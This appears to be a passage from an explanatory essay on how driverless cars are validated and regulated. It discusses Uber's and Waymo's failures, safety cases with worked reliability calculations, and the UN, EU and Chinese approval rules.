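Uber's software failed at classification, prediction and braking. It never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, because its designers had made no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's lane. It then waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added because the system raised many false alarms and the company wanted to avoid needless hard braking. If a crash was unavoidable by the end of the delay,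 the software only slowed the car gently and relied on the safety driver to do anything more.

The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had assumed in its design that the driver would be alert, but did little to ensure that. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17.

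Uber reran the event with newer software, which would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The result shows that the company repaired this failure, but not how the new software would respond to a person in a wheelchair or someone carrying a ladder.

### Sensible rules in the wrong place

Most of these failures involve a rule that makes sense in other situations. Cars should generally avoid blocking buses, steer away from hazards, clear the lane after a minor crash and not brake for every false alarm. In each case, the system lacked a requirement that would override the rule, such as "do not move while a person may be under the car". Engineers can miss this problem if they test each rule only in the situation they wrote it for.

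This suggests a more direct method than adding random scenarios: engineers could list every rule that makes the car move off, change lanes or delay braking, then look for situations in which a more important duty forbids that action. A team that asked when a car must not clear the way for a bus would probably have found the school bus case quickly.

Road authorities also designed many of the missed cues for people, without software in mind. Cones, stop arms and a weaving patrol car work because drivers know what they are for. Even a driver who has never seen a traffic break can guess that the police do not want anyone to pass.

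### Showing that a fix works

Replaying recorded incidents with the new software can show that the known cause is gone, but the school-bus case shows why this is not enough. A car can illegally pass a school bus because of a bad prediction, a missed signal or a wrong answer from a remote agent. Drivers and regulators care whether the car passes the bus, so engineers need to count every illegal pass, whatever its cause.

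They also need enough encounters. If cars with the old software drove past one in 200 stopped school buses, then 600 consecutive encounters without a violation would be good evidence that the rate had fallen. Showing at least a tenfold drop would take 6,000. A fleet that met 300 stopped buses per school day would reach 600 encounters in two school days and 6,000 in 20. Waymo finished installing its fix in 12 days and has not published how many buses its cars met in that time.

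Closed lanes are rarer, but crews plan most closures in advance, so a company can send cars to them with a trained specialist at the wheel. If the old software entered one closed lane in 50 and the new software entered none in 150, that would show an improvement, provided that the closures varied in layout, lighting and traffic. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists, so it can collect this evidence during the ban.

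A fix can also create the opposite fault. A car that gives more weight to staying still might wait behind a parked bus whose driver has left the lights on, or block an ambulance. Engineers have to measure both kinds of error, as with the monitors that brake too readily.

According to Wilson, Waymo argues that the recall process does not suit software that improves continuously. The argument has some merit because Waymo can correct thousands of cars in days without a visit to a garage, but this speed also makes it easy to release a correction before there is evidence that it works. Limiting the cars' operation until that evidence exists solves much of this problem. Waymo did this on freeways in April and May but refused to do it around Austin's schools.

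Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it must now show the state's DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operational design domain. The DMV has not published the level of performance it requires.

### How few injuries and repeated violations can both be true

Most violations do not end in a crash. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, 100 passes would injure 0.1 children on average, far too few to notice among the 183 injury crashes in Waymo's record. The lack of collisions so far is also weak evidence that passing a bus is safe, because after 23 passes without a collision, the chance of one per pass could still be as high as 12 percent.

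Waymo's recall report says that the sensors its cars use to detect and avoid people kept working while the cars passed the buses. That reduces the danger, but the sensors cannot detect a child through a bus. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 11 metres to stop. If a child runs out 6 metres ahead, the car will hit the child at about 19 miles per hour. The law requires drivers to wait because even an instant reaction would not prevent such a collision.

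The freeway cases do not conflict with the crash record at all, because Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeway driving.

Waymo judges the violations against its overall safety record, reasoning that a fleet that repeats a few errors can still be much safer than the drivers it replaces. When it announced the school-bus recall, it also cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board had considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

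That argument is a strong one against taking the cars off the road. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. Suppose a pause during school hours meant that humans drove an extra 5,000 miles a day for 180 school days. That could lead to nearly three extra injury crashes. If the pause also prevented 20 illegal passes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a child, it would prevent an average of 0.02 such collisions. With these invented numbers, the pause would do more harm than good. But the calculation doesn't justify tolerating the fault, since waiting for a stopped school bus delays a passenger by only a minute or two.

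Regulators and school districts base their conclusion on how the cars behave. The law protects each schoolchild and road worker, even when other people are safer on average. California acted without waiting for an injury because it saw a problem that recurred after a correction as the hazard, and this is the strongest part of its case. Waymo tried twice to keep its cars out of closed lanes and failed both times. Those failures are evidence about how it validates changes, and it uses the same process to approve changes to behaviour that nobody has complained about yet.

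The crash record supports Waymo's claim that its cars injure fewer people on city streets, but the cases support the regulators' doubt about whether the company can tell when it has fixed a problem. Under the standards for a right choice, the cars at the school buses broke a written rule and drove worse than a competent driver would have, even if the fleet's total harm was low.

### What case reports leave out

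Investigators see only the incidents that somebody recorded. Austin's school buses carry cameras that capture vehicles passing the stop arm, which helps explain why so many of Waymo's known violations come from that city. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but the difference does not show that the cars drove worse in Austin. NHTSA opened its first investigation over a single media report, and judged that similar earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

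The reports also omit how often the cars encountered stopped school buses, so they cannot be used to calculate a violation rate. Austin's 23 violations would be alarming in 500 encounters but much less so in 50,000. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but no public document gives the answer. A fair comparison would also need the violation rate for human drivers on the same streets. Five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January, which suggests that this rate is not low.

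The company keeps most of the information about how the car made its decisions. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decisions behind each incident and to supply video with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. The public gets a few paragraphs in a recall report. The June freeway report uses the phrase "and/or", which leaves unclear whether the software failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and drove in anyway.

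Companies can also shape what investigators learn. In their first meetings with officials after the 2023 crash, Cruise's staff did not mention that the taxi had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that the staff had relied on a video to show the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had sometimes kept officials from seeing the video properly.

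## The safety case and the decision to approve

A regulator deciding whether to approve a driverless car may receive a proof about its decision rules, a million simulated tests, a few hundred track runs and the log of a supervised trial. The proof covers every run but depends on its assumptions, the simulated tests are only as accurate as the simulator, and the trial is realistic but short. No formula combines this evidence, so a safety case organizes it by dividing one large claim about the car into smaller claims, each narrow enough for one or two kinds of evidence to support.

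In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) describe three parts of a safety case: an explicit claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. Developers can easily leave out the argument, because a large set of test results can be mistaken for one.

### A small safety case: stopping for a school bus

Suppose a developer claims that its car will stop for a school bus showing its signals and stay stopped until the signals end, with at most one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters. (The rates in this example are illustrative.) This claim can be divided into four smaller claims, one for each of the three stages of the decision and one for carrying it out.

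| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that could defeat it | Service signal that would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive: the car detects the lights and stop arm in time | Recorded encounters, plus track tests at dusk and in low sun | The recorded buses and lighting resemble those where the car will drive | Video shows active signals that the car missed or detected late |
| Reason: it concludes that it has to wait until the signals end | Simulated encounters from many directions, and replays of past incidents | The simulations include the positions that confuse the prediction software | The log classifies the waiting car as blocking the bus |
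| Select: it never chooses to pass while it believes the signals are active | Model checking of the decision rules | The rules in the model match those installed in the car | The car sets off while its log still shows active signals |
| Act: it stops short of the bus and stays still | Brake tests on wet and dry roads and on slopes | Tyres and road grip are no worse than in the tests | The car stops well past the planned point, or creeps forward |

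A false assumption can defeat a sub-claim even if all the accompanying test results are correct. Waymo's 2025 fault belongs in the second row. Simulated tests would have caught it only if they had included a car waiting where the software would classify it as blocking the bus.

#### Adding up the sub-claims

Every illegal pass involves a failure in at least one stage. If these four stages cover every way to fail, then:

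rate of illegal passes ≤ perceive + reason + select + act

Each term on the right is the share of encounters in which that stage fails. The sum is an upper limit even if the failures are connected, so the developer doesn't have to show that they are independent. The developer could allow 4 failures per 100,000 encounters for perceiving and 2 for each of the other three stages, which adds up to the target of 10 per 100,000.

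By the rule of three, showing that perception failures stay within their allowance requires 75,000 encounters without a miss. A test fleet that met 300 stopped buses per school day would take 250 school days, well over a school year. The developer could collect many of these encounters by silent running, because who is driving affects what the cameras detect less than it affects the car's later choices.

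According to the proof in the third row, the car never makes that mistake if the assumptions hold. The allowance of 2 per 100,000 therefore covers cases where an assumption is false, such as when a car has the wrong version of the rules. The developer needs evidence of how often such cases occur.

Strong evidence for one sub-claim can't make up for weak evidence for another. If the developer had only 15,000 encounters, all without a failure, the upper limit on the perception failure rate would be 20 per 100,000, twice the target for the whole car, regardless of any proof or brake test. The developer could collect more encounters, or ask for an approval that excludes streets near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it has enough.

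Confidence that every claim holds also falls as the number of claims grows. A 95 percent limit is wrong up to one time in 20, so a set of four could contain a wrong one up to one time in five. To have 95 percent confidence in all four, the developer would need about 98.75 percent in each, which raises the number of encounters needed to support the perception claim from 75,000 to about 110,000.

#### The missing sub-claim

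The four rows do not cover errors by remote agents, such as the one in Austin on 12 January 2026, when an agent wrongly told a Waymo car that the bus's signals were not active. The case needs a fifth sub-claim, that remote help does not release the car too soon. Trials could measure this by asking agents about recorded scenes, including some that are hard to see. If the car asks for help in one encounter in 100 and the agent gives a wrong answer one time in 200, remote help alone adds 5 illegal passes per 100,000 encounters, which is half the target.

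More tests of the original four sub-claims would not have exposed this gap. Someone has to ask what the list leaves out, and no calculation can confirm that they have found everything.

### UL 4600 and the York guidance

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, helps developers find such gaps. It requires a safety case but sets no pass marks for driving and prescribes no particular tests. It gives long lists of topics and known pitfalls that the case has to address, including maintenance, misuse and the people who interact with the vehicle. It also requires independent assessment, and measurements in service that would show if a claim in the case were false. The last column of the table above lists signals of this kind.

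*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues at the University of York, 2022) sets out a more step-by-step method. Its eight stages start with the operating context and end with verification. One stage covers what the system does outside its intended context. For the school-bus claim, that could mean a bus with broken lights, or an old school bus converted into a camper van.

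A companion York guide from 2021 covers components that learn from data. It separates the data that developers use to build and tune a model from the data used to verify it. If the developers could see the verification data, they might tune the network to the buses in that data, and a good score would then be weak evidence that it works well on others.

Both methods make a safety case easier to examine, but they don't specify how many encounters are enough or how much risk a regulator should accept. Two competent teams could therefore follow the same guidance and set very different targets.

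### Does a developer's own case seek confirmation?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to look for ways it could be unsafe.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than 30 years.

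The usual reply is that a safety case can be built around attempts to defeat it. Reviewers can take each assumption in the third column and look for a situation in which it is false. An open list of assumptions gives them more to challenge than a certificate does. This works only if the reviewers are independent and can refuse approval.

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) raised the same concern about the draft UN rules. It warned US regulators that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and asked for independent assessment by the road-safety agency NHTSA or outside experts. The risk is greater in the United States because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly acts after the vehicles are on the road.

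How much a review adds depends on how often it rejects unsound safety cases. Suppose 80 percent of the cases developers submit are sound, and a reviewer approves all of these. If the reviewer also approves 90 percent of the unsound cases, about 82 percent of the approved cases are sound, compared with 80 percent if there were no review. If the reviewer approves only 20 percent of the unsound cases, about 95 percent of the approved cases are sound. A regulator could estimate how often reviewers approve unsound cases by giving them some cases with deliberate errors.

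### The UN, EU and Chinese rules

#### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The rules require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems throughout the life of the driving system and to show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must also have evidence from simulation, track tests and road trials that the system is at least as safe as a competent human driver, and must monitor and report on its performance in service. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as the basis of the whole approach.

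The forum adopted two parallel texts. One is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is also open to countries that do not require this approval, such as the United States. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft, the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations, though the rules may still influence what American regulators expect.

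The type-approval regulation can't take effect before late January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that they had six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Early reports that the rules would take effect within about a month were wrong about this regulation.

The January draft contained no quantitative performance limits. One requirement, quoted by Sidley, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS means the automated driving system. No system can be guaranteed never to cause a collision, so the authority has to judge whether the evidence comes close enough to showing this. Session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the drafters chose to rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

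This choice suits a system that can meet far more situations than anyone could list. It also gives authorities enough discretion that one might accept a case another would reject. UN experts are writing guidance on what evidence to expect, and the working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The international motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

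#### EU Regulation 2022/1426

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since September 2022, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. They cover vehicles that work in a set area, on a set route or in a car park. The approval authority assesses the safety concept, audits the manufacturer's safety management, and uses spot checks and tests to see whether the documents match the vehicle. If satisfied, it treats the remaining risk as acceptable for entry into service. The manufacturer stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

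Unlike the January UN draft, the regulation sets some measurable limits. At up to 60 kilometres per hour in towns and on rural roads, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian in unobstructed view who crosses at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 kilometres per hour before impact. The taxi in the earlier example, with a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, slowed from 50 to about 32 kilometres per hour, so it would narrowly fail. But no car could meet this limit if the pedestrian stepped out 2 metres ahead. The result therefore depends on how testers lay out the scenario, and the regulation suggests using crash-test programmes as guidance.

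The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria for overall safety. A suggested criterion, given in a footnote, is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the 2013 American rate of 1.09. Demonstrating the suggested rate by the rule of three would take 30 million hours without a death.

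No company could do that before approval, and the EU limits how quickly it could do so afterwards. Under the small-series scheme, manufacturers may register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law. Working ten hours a day each, 1,500 vehicles would need about five and a half years to do it. In March 2026, the EU lifted this limit for automated valet parking, where cars move slowly in known places (Connected Automated Driving, *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment*, 2026).

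The regulation also requires cars to record certain events, each with the time, place and software version. These events include questions to a remote operator and the replies, so under this rule the record of the January incident in Austin would have contained the agent's wrong answer. Breaches of traffic law aren't on the list, so a car that illegally passed a school bus without asking a remote operator, colliding or making an emergency manoeuvre might not have to record the mistake.

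#### China's mandatory standard

China announced a mandatory national safety standard for autonomous driving systems in August 2026, to take effect on 1 July 2027. It covers cars, buses and lorries at Level 3, where a driver must take over on request, and Level 4, where the system needs no driver within its stated conditions. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must manage safety throughout the product's life and run simulation, field and road tests. Level 3 vehicles must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. The standard does not cover automated parking.

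The Chinese representative told the UN working group in January that China's rules followed the UN draft and added more detailed provisions. Detailed tests make it easier to compare manufacturers and harder for one to win approval with a well-written argument. But they can also encourage companies to prepare for the listed tests and neglect other situations.

| | UN rules | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | China's standard |
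|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Safety case, audits, simulation, track and road tests | Safety concept, audits, set scenarios, simulation and tests | Life-cycle safety management, simulation, field and road tests |
| Performance limits | None with numbers in the January draft | Some, mainly for avoiding collisions | More detailed provisions than the UN draft |
| After approval | Monitoring and reporting | Monitoring and reporting | Safety management continues |
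| In effect | Late January 2027 at the earliest, for the type-approval text | September 2022 | 1 July 2027 |

### Moving the uncertainty onto public roads

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Magnus Eriksson (2026) of Lund University argues that European regulators have responded in three ways to autonomous vehicles whose systems they can't fully inspect. They limit where the vehicles may drive, test overall behaviour instead of individual components, and rely on road tests and monitoring after sale. Eriksson thinks that, as a result, approval never settles the uncertainty, and testing continues after deployment with the public as its subjects.

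Under the EU regulation, the authority accepts a remaining risk that nobody has measured, then learns from service data whether it was right to. Pedestrians have not agreed to this risk, and someone crossing the road can't avoid a driverless car the way a patient can refuse to join a drug trial.

No trial of reasonable length can measure rare failures in advance. The best argument for staged approval is that the alternatives don't remove this uncertainty either. Regulators could ban the vehicles, which would leave people exposed to crashes caused by human drivers, or approve them without limits and learn from many more crashes.

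A small fleet also limits the harm a fault can do before the cars are stopped. Suppose a new fault causes one serious injury per million miles, and it takes two months after the first injury to investigate and stop the cars. If each car drives 3,000 miles a month, a fleet of 100 will cause an average of 0.6 further injuries in that time, and a fleet of 10,000 will cause 60.

This defence depends on regulators using the stages. They need to decide in advance which results would widen the approval and which would end it, as Utah did for only one of its two prescribing trials. They also need complete data. Consumer Reports asks for the miles driven as well as the number of crashes. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, complains that oversight is split between countries that share little data, and it wants an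 EU agency to investigate serious collisions. Without such arrangements, Eriksson's criticism is hard to answer, because the public takes the risk and regulators may not learn much from it.

### A licence that widens as evidence grows

Tate and colleagues proposed more formal staging for the US Air Force's research laboratory. They modelled it on the driving licence, which lets the holder drive certain vehicles for certain purposes but doesn't guarantee that they will never crash. A system would receive a licence for specified missions in specified settings, and broader licences as evidence grew.

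Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Strong wind makes it drift and misjudge its speed, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. Its licences might progress in this order:

1. Light wind over flat ground.
2. Either strong wind or ground with obstacles, but not both.
3. General operation.

The restriction in the second step matters because testing a system under two conditions separately does not show how it performs when they occur together. A drone might fail on one in 1,000 flights in strong wind over open ground, and on one in 1,000 among buildings on a calm day, but on one in 20 among buildings in strong wind.

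Testers would score the drone's behaviour against an independent standard, which Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle. The standard doesn't have to specify the best action in advance. For example, choosing a good path across rough ground may be difficult, but anyone can recognise that a robot has got stuck.

Developers sometimes build a check into the product as a run-time monitor, which then needs its own test. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's transponder software, where developers had made a check for misaligned data part of the program. The developers set no standard for how the check should behave, so they didn't know how often the data were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

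Licensing makes explicit the limits of the evidence, which a single yes-or-no approval can hide. The comparison with people is weaker in other ways, since a software licence may cover thousands of identical copies rather than one driver. A driver's abilities also change slowly, whereas an overnight update may change how a system behaves. Tate and colleagues therefore want regular recertification for systems that learn in service, and suggest that testing of such systems may never end.

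### Aviation and autonomous weapons

Aviation regulators have detailed software standards, but these fit trained networks badly. Engineers normally trace each part of a program to a requirement and check that their tests have run every line. A trained network may have millions of learned numbers but only a few lines of code, which repeat the same multiplications, so one test can run every line and still provide almost no evidence about the network's behaviour.

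New standards therefore focus on the data and the training process. In November 2025 the European regulator EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leave out systems that act without human oversight. At that time, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still developing ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for machine learning. Its first version is for models whose training ends before they enter service. Neither document would be enough to approve a learned system that replaces the pilot.

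The US Department of Defense sets validation requirements for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. Civilian rules for cars have no close equivalent, since few road users deliberately look for a car's weaknesses. The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator.

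The directive is unusually specific about changes to a weapon. After the initial operational tests, developers must rerun software tests on each new version to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. They must also identify any new operating states (modes the weapon could not enter before) and test its behaviour in each one. Changes to how the weapon moves between states may require new tests of the whole system. The directive specifies this process in detail but sets no maximum failure rate for the weapon.

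### What an update must trigger

An update can make part of a safety case out of date. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that further training changes a network's internal weights, so earlier proofs and validation results no longer apply to it. The developer needs new evidence for the retrained network, even if the original passed every test.

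The developer doesn't have to start again from nothing. The list of hazards, the test scenarios and the recorded encounters are still useful, though the old results are not. A well-organised safety case shows which claims depend on the part that changed. For the school-bus example:

| Change | Sub-claims to reopen | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained camera network | Perceive, and reason, which uses its output | Results on stored and new encounters |
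| New prediction software | Reason | Simulations, replays and a review of every rule that uses the predictions |
| Revised decision rules | Select | A new model check |
| Different vehicle | Perceive and act | Tests with the new sensor positions and brakes |
| New state | All four, and remote help | Local law, bus designs and roads |

The second row describes Waymo's August 2025 release. The fault lay in how the older rule about not blocking buses used the new predictions, so a review limited to the new code would have missed it.

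Stored encounters make frequent updates more practical, since a computer can run a new network on 75,000 recordings overnight. But the recordings become a weaker test with repeated use, because engineers who correct the network after each poor result gradually fit it to them. The developer should add new encounters for each update and keep some that the engineers never see.

Tate and colleagues warn that a new requirement means both changing the system and licensing it again, possibly with narrower limits. A company that budgets only for the change will be under pressure to argue that the old approval still applies.

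Regulators need to know which software version caused an incident. The EU regulation requires an identifier for software relevant to approval, and it requires manufacturers to comply with separate UN rules on managing updates. An authority can then trace a cluster of incidents to a particular release and ask which part of the safety case covered it.

A safety case can become outdated even when the car's software hasn't changed. If a state introduces a new design of stop arm for school buses, the assumption that real buses resemble the recorded ones may become false. The developer then has to reopen the sub-claim about perceiving, and may have to keep the cars away from those buses until it has tested the cars with the new design.
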